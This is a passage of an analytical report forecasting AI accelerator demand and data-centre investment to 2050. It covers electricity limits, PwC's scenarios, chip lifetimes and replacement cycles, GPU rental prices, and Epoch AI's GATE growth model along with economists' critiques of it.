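The 1% share is an assumption, not a physical limit. Running all the accelerators sold by mid-2026 at full load would already take about 40 GW of facility power, more than 1% of the world's electricity. Shiller doubts that power will be a major constraint in the long run. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 300 TWh a year costs $60 billion, far less than companies spend on accelerators.

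The method is more useful for testing forecasts of computing power. Shiller's five scenarios for 2050 range from 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁷ operations per second, depending on how long chip production and performance keep growing. The middle scenario, 3 × 10²⁵, would fit within 1% of today's electricity if efficiency improved 26% a year for 25 years, which is slower than the recent rate of 34%. The highest scenario would need 51% a year to fit within the same 1%, or 38% if AI got 10% of today's electricity.

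Over such a long period, efficiency affects the ceiling far more than AI's share of the world's power does. Raising the share from 1% to 10% raises the ceiling tenfold, while fast rather than slow efficiency gains through 2050 raise it about 125-fold.

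## Investment to 2050, chip replacement and AI's effect on growth

Forecasters can also forecast demand to 2050 by projecting how much the world will invest in data centres. The number of accelerators this money buys depends on how long each chip stays in use and how fast the economy grows. Neither matters much in a forecast for the next two or three years.

### The PwC and Oxford Economics projection

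The consultancy PwC commissioned Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, to project data centre investment across 46 countries and territories. In the central scenario, capital spending totals $31.6 trillion through 2050, in 2025 dollars. Annual spending rises from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. Oxford Economics built the projection in three stages.

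1. Project each country's demand for digital services, using a logistic adoption curve and the country's economic growth, then convert the world total into megawatts of computing equipment.
2. Divide that capacity among countries, using 11 variables such as electricity prices and semiconductor trade, and projects already planned up to 2030.
3. Multiply capacity by the cost of buildings and equipment, replacing the equipment every four to six years.

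Equipment, including accelerators, servers, storage and networking, accounts for 70% of spending in 2026 and 93% in 2050. Annual equipment spending triples, from $560 billion to nearly $1.7 trillion. Construction spending falls by about half, from $240 billion to $130 billion, because by 2050 companies are mostly putting new equipment in buildings they already have.

PwC estimates that every $1 of construction commits the industry to about $12 of equipment. In 2026, equipment spending is $2.30 for every $1 of construction, so five sets of equipment over a building's 20-year life, or one every four years, would cost almost $12. With a six-year cycle, the figure would be about $8, unless each set cost more than the last. PwC expects the cost per megawatt to rise because GPUs will make up more of the equipment.

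| Scenario | Total to 2050 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | about $50 trillion | every country takes up AI at the past pace of the United Arab Emirates |
| Central | $31.6 trillion | fairly open trade in chips and computing |
| Domestic hosting | $29.5 trillion | countries keep essential computing at home |
| Chip export controls | $25.5 trillion | the American and Chinese trade restrictions escalate |
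| Slower adoption | about $22 trillion | AI use falls short, and operators cut GPU purchases first |

PwC regards the central scenario as the most likely but gives no probabilities. Under export controls, annual spending is half the central figure in 2030 but 8% above the central figure by 2050, because countries are catching up.

PwC's central scenario keeps data centre spending at a nearly constant share of the world economy. World output was about $105 trillion in 2025. If it grows 3% a year, the scenario's spending is 0.7% of output in 2026 ($800 billion) and 0.8% in 2050 ($1.8 trillion). If accelerators make up half of capital spending, SemiAnalysis's November forecast of $923 billion for accelerators in 2030 implies a total of about $1.85 trillion. Even after its first large cut, SemiAnalysis therefore expected spending to reach PwC's 2050 level 20 years earlier.

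If accelerators also make up half of spending in 2050, companies will spend $900 billion on them that year. At $35,000 each, that buys 26 million chips, a little over twice as many as in 2026. The $35,000 price is the weakest part of this conversion. PwC's projection includes no sharp rise or fall in chip prices, while SemiAnalysis expects spending per unit of silicon to fall by a third in both 2028 and 2029.

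### How lifetime sets replacement demand

Once the stock of accelerators stops growing, companies buy chips only to replace old ones. On average,

annual purchases = stock ÷ lifetime

Keeping 100 million chips running takes 25 million new ones a year if each lasts four years, but only 12.5 million if each lasts eight. Doubling the lifetime therefore halves chip makers' sales.

Lifetime matters much less while the stock is growing fast. If purchases multiply by G each year and chips last L years, then

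purchases ÷ stock = (1 − 1/G) ÷ (1 − 1/G^L)

The table applies this to a stock that has reached 100 million chips.

| Growth per year | Purchases, four-year life | Purchases, eight-year life | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 million | 12.5 million | 50% |
| 10% | 29 million | 17 million | 41% |
| 50% | 42 million | 35 million | 16% |
| 150% | 62 million | 60 million | 3% |

The world's computing power has been growing about 150% a year, so a forecaster can almost ignore chip lifetimes when projecting demand for 2027. In a projection for 2050, an error in the assumed lifetime could change the result by a factor of two.

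Dividing the stock of chips by their lifetime gives only average annual replacements, because a boom leaves behind many chips of similar age. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), which the figures here follow with a six-year lifetime, a fleet growing 50% a year has 61% of its chips in their first two years, compared with 33% in a fleet that has stopped growing. If growth suddenly stopped, purchases would fall from 37% of the stock to 5% in the first year, because only that share would be due for replacement. Replacements would then rise every year, reaching 37% in the sixth year as the last chips of the boom retired. The long-run average is 17%, but sales in any particular year could be far above or below it.

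### How long accelerators stay in use

Accelerators rarely wear out within the periods that forecasters assume. A common claim that 9% of GPUs fail each year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when GPU and memory faults interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year.

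Delta's figures are limited evidence because they rest on six replaced cards, and the H100 rate on only two. The chips were also used less heavily than they would be in continuous AI training. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's A100s were busy about half the time and its new H100s about a fifth. They also estimated that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover temporary failures, so a company needs extra chips even when few fail permanently.

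Cloud companies have kept some GPUs for a long time. Google's cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after launch. These ages overstate how long the average chip was in service, because companies keep buying a chip for several years after its launch. Operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use GPUs intensively for five to six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

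Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, give a much shorter figure of around three years from delivery to retirement, in line with warranty periods. They built a working cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year, which shows that a chip retired from a large data centre can still do useful work elsewhere. A forecaster who treats every retired chip as scrapped will overestimate replacement demand, though perhaps not by much, because old chips use far more energy per token. Cao and colleagues found them economical only where electricity is cheap.

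Company accounts are a poor guide to how long a chip will stay in use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that firms spread the cost of accelerators over five or six years. Investors dispute that choice. The investor Michael Burry argues that the true life is three years or less, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an analysis for investors, finds the companies' estimates reasonable.

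The dispute over depreciation periods concerns reported profit. A $40,000 chip reduces reported profit by $10,000 a year if depreciated over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight, but the company pays the same amount either way and can stop using the chip at any time. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was worthwhile.

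### What old chips earn

An owner with space and power to spare will keep a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour and its rent at $1.02 to $1.58, six years after Amazon first offered it at $4.10. If the rent keeps falling 18% a year, it will reach the running cost in another five to seven years, when the A100 will be 11 to 13 years old.

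A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's working life. An A100 needs about 0.8 kW of facility power and earns around $1.30 an hour, or $1.60 per kilowatt-hour. A B200 needs about 2 kW and rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026, or $3.40 per kilowatt-hour. A company that can't get more electricity may therefore replace A100s that are still profitable, provided the extra income covers the cost of the new chips.

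H100 rents have fallen a long way since the chip was new, but not steadily.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | short-term average |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | short-term |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | completed transactions |

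The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The September price comes from 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report that attributes a 22% rise in one month to the shortage of newer chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour in October, well above the transaction price of $2.74. Most rentals are private deals, so no single series reliably measures what an old chip is worth.

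Patel argues that an H100 was worth more in early 2026 than three years earlier. Newer models are better and cheaper to run, so the same chip can produce more tokens, and each token is more valuable. Patel reasons that while chips are scarce, their price depends on the value of the work they can do. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and some AI developers had agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for another two or three years.

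Patel also sets out the opposing view. About every two years, Nvidia releases a chip with three or four times the performance of the previous one for at most twice the price. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2.00 in 2024 would rent for about $1.00 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

The rise in rents after October 2025 supports Patel's view, but rents are still far below those of 2023. An H100 may do more valuable work than it did when new, yet its owner earns much less from it. Resale prices support the opposing view. Cao and colleagues report that by March 2026, an A100 that cost $12,000 at launch sold for $1,900, and a V100 that cost $10,000 sold for $60. These prices probably understate what installed chips are worth, because the buyer of a loose chip still needs a server, a network and a powered building. At the rents and running costs above, an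 installed A100 rented out all the time would earn back $1,900 in about three months.

For 2050, the opposing view is probably the better guide to rents. If the stock has stopped growing, buyers have as many chips as they are willing to pay for, and the shortage that now supports rents for old chips would be over. Lifetimes would then depend on how fast new chips improve. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) suggests that replacement cycles may already be lengthening as progress in chip manufacturing slows. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that cheap open models lengthen the lives of older GPUs by giving them useful work. PwC's four to six years is reasonable if chips keep improving quickly, but eight years or more is plausible if they don't.

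### The GATE model

PwC's projection assumes that the economy determines spending on computing. In Epoch AI's GATE model, spending on computing also changes the economy. Computing power automates work, which raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides this loop into three modules.

The AI development module turns investment into computing power:

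change in computing stock = investment × computing per dollar − 30% of the stock

The 30% covers both broken and outdated hardware. Keeping the stock constant therefore means buying 30% of it each year, compared with 17% to 25% under PwC's replacement cycle. The model multiplies the stock by the efficiency of AI software to get "effective compute". Software improvements apply to the whole stock at once, while hardware improvements apply only to chips bought afterwards.

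Research spending raises the efficiency of both. For hardware,

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is computing per dollar, R is research spending, and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is positive, each further improvement takes more research. H also grows more slowly as it approaches a physical limit.

Fast expansion costs more than slow expansion, because factories and suppliers can't keep up. If new computing equals a fraction x of the existing stock, its cost rises above the basic price by a factor of

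((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

The constants a and χ set how severe the bottlenecks are, and GATE uses values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, buying an amount equal to 30% of the stock costs 1.3 times the basic price, buying 100% costs 2.3 times, and buying 200% costs 4.3 times.

The automation module links compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. Below a lower threshold of training compute, the share stays at its starting level. Between that threshold and the amount needed for full automation, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the two thresholds are five powers of ten apart, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another fifth of the tasks that were not automated at the start. Extra compute at inference can also extend what a model can do, within limits. The number of "digital workers" doing a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute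 needed to match one person's work.

The macroeconomic module combines people and digital workers with capital and a fixed resource such as land:

output = A × (labour tasks)^(1 − α − μ) × (capital)^α × (fixed resource)^μ

A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant, and α and μ set the importance of capital and the fixed resource. A single imaginary planner divides output between consumption, computing, research and other capital to maximise people's long-run welfare.

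### GATE's results

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post introducing the model, reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its share at the time. In the model, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation. Most of the investment comes before the benefits, because the model's planner knows how valuable full automation will be. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even a very expensive effort to automate their work sooner can pay off in the model.

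Some of the results are clearly wrong as forecasts. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the default settings give optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five technology companies that the IEA tracks spent a little over $400 billion on capital projects that year. The same settings give economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

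Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as its own forecasts, and as much less reliable as numbers than as a guide to how investment and automation affect each other. The software that solves the model can also make errors for some settings. GATE contains no market prices, so a forecaster has to supply a price per chip to convert its investment figures into a number of accelerators.

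### The economists' objections

Many economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimates that it will add less than 2% to American output over ten years. If accelerator sales stayed at a fixed share of output, an increase that small would barely raise them.

One reason for expecting a small effect is that tasks depend on one another. If AI writes building plans instantly but people still have to lay the bricks, houses don't appear much faster. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and GATE includes it through a constant ρ, which is more negative when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of work in a share f of tasks and the displaced workers all move to the remaining ones. GATE's equations then limit the economy's total labour input, compared with an economy without AI, to

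(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

The table gives this limit for the default ρ of −0.65 and for a much stronger bottleneck. The middle column also uses the default ρ, but shows the limit if displaced workers stop working.

| Tasks automated | Default | Default, workers don't move | Strong bottleneck (ρ = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 345× | 35× | 22× |

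Bottlenecks make a large difference, but partial automation can still raise output a great deal, a point Potlogea and Ho rely on in their reply. With the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They also ran the model with three added obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

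This reply leaves open how soon AI will automate 30% or 40% of tasks. In GATE, enough computing eventually automates every task, including physical work that would need robots, and the model doesn't include shortages of training data. If a third of tasks could not be automated for decades, growth would eventually slow no matter how many chips companies bought.

Adjustment costs are a second objection. GATE includes them, but its default investment of $25 trillion suggests that they are set far too low or that something else is missing. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since a company that pays for AI research can't capture all of its benefits. But adding this to the model barely changes initial investment, and adding investors' doubts as well lowers it only from 24% of output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that they can't fully explain the gap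 between modeled and actual investment, and that investors may see important problems the model omits.

Energy and materials could also hold back growth. GATE has no separate limit on electricity or chip factories, but it caps computing at the point where the heat it produces would equal 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth. That cap is about 100 million times the computing power of today's chips, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would take 20 years to reach it. Shortages of power stations, chip factories and EUV tools would slow the industry much earlier.

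Other critics think GATE is too conservative. It leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could speed up growth further, and it rules out scenarios in which AI systems improve their own software very rapidly without a boom in the wider economy. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confidence in either extreme is hard to justify. GATE shows that standard economic theory allows very fast growth if AI can replace most labour, but it offers little evidence about when that will happen, and a forecast of chip sales in 2050 depends on that timing.

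### Chip spending in 2050 under slow and fast growth

The effect of growth on accelerator sales is easiest to see if spending stays at a fixed share of output. SemiAnalysis's $392 billion for 2026 is about 0.36% of a world economy of $108 trillion. At 3% growth, spending in 2050 is

$392 billion × 1.03²⁴ = $800 billion

The table repeats this for faster growth. It assumes that a chip still costs $35,000, lasts five years and needs 2 kW at the facility.

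| World economic growth | Output in 2050 | Spending on accelerators | Chips bought in 2050 | Power for the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $220 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 23 million | 215 GW |
| 10% a year | $1,070 trillion | $3.9 trillion | 110 million | 920 GW |
| 3% to 2035, then 20% | $2,170 trillion | $7.9 trillion | 225 million | 1,600 GW |
| 20% a year | $8,600 trillion | $31 trillion | 890 million | 6,400 GW |

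The first row is close to PwC's central scenario and to the 200 GW of AI demand derived from Fan and colleagues' electricity projection. This agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right, because all three assume fairly ordinary economic growth. At full power, the chips in the third row would use about 14,000 TWh a year, nearly half of the electricity the world uses now, and those in the last row would use almost twice the world's current total. An economy growing that fast could build many more power stations, but a forecaster would have to show that it could build them in time.

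The share of output invested in computing matters as much as the growth rate. If that share rose to 10%, as in GATE, and half of the investment went to accelerators, companies would spend $11 trillion on them in 2050 even with 3% growth. That is more than in the third row, where the economy is ten times as large. But a 10% share is unlikely to last with ordinary growth, because investors would stop paying for so much computing if it failed to raise output.
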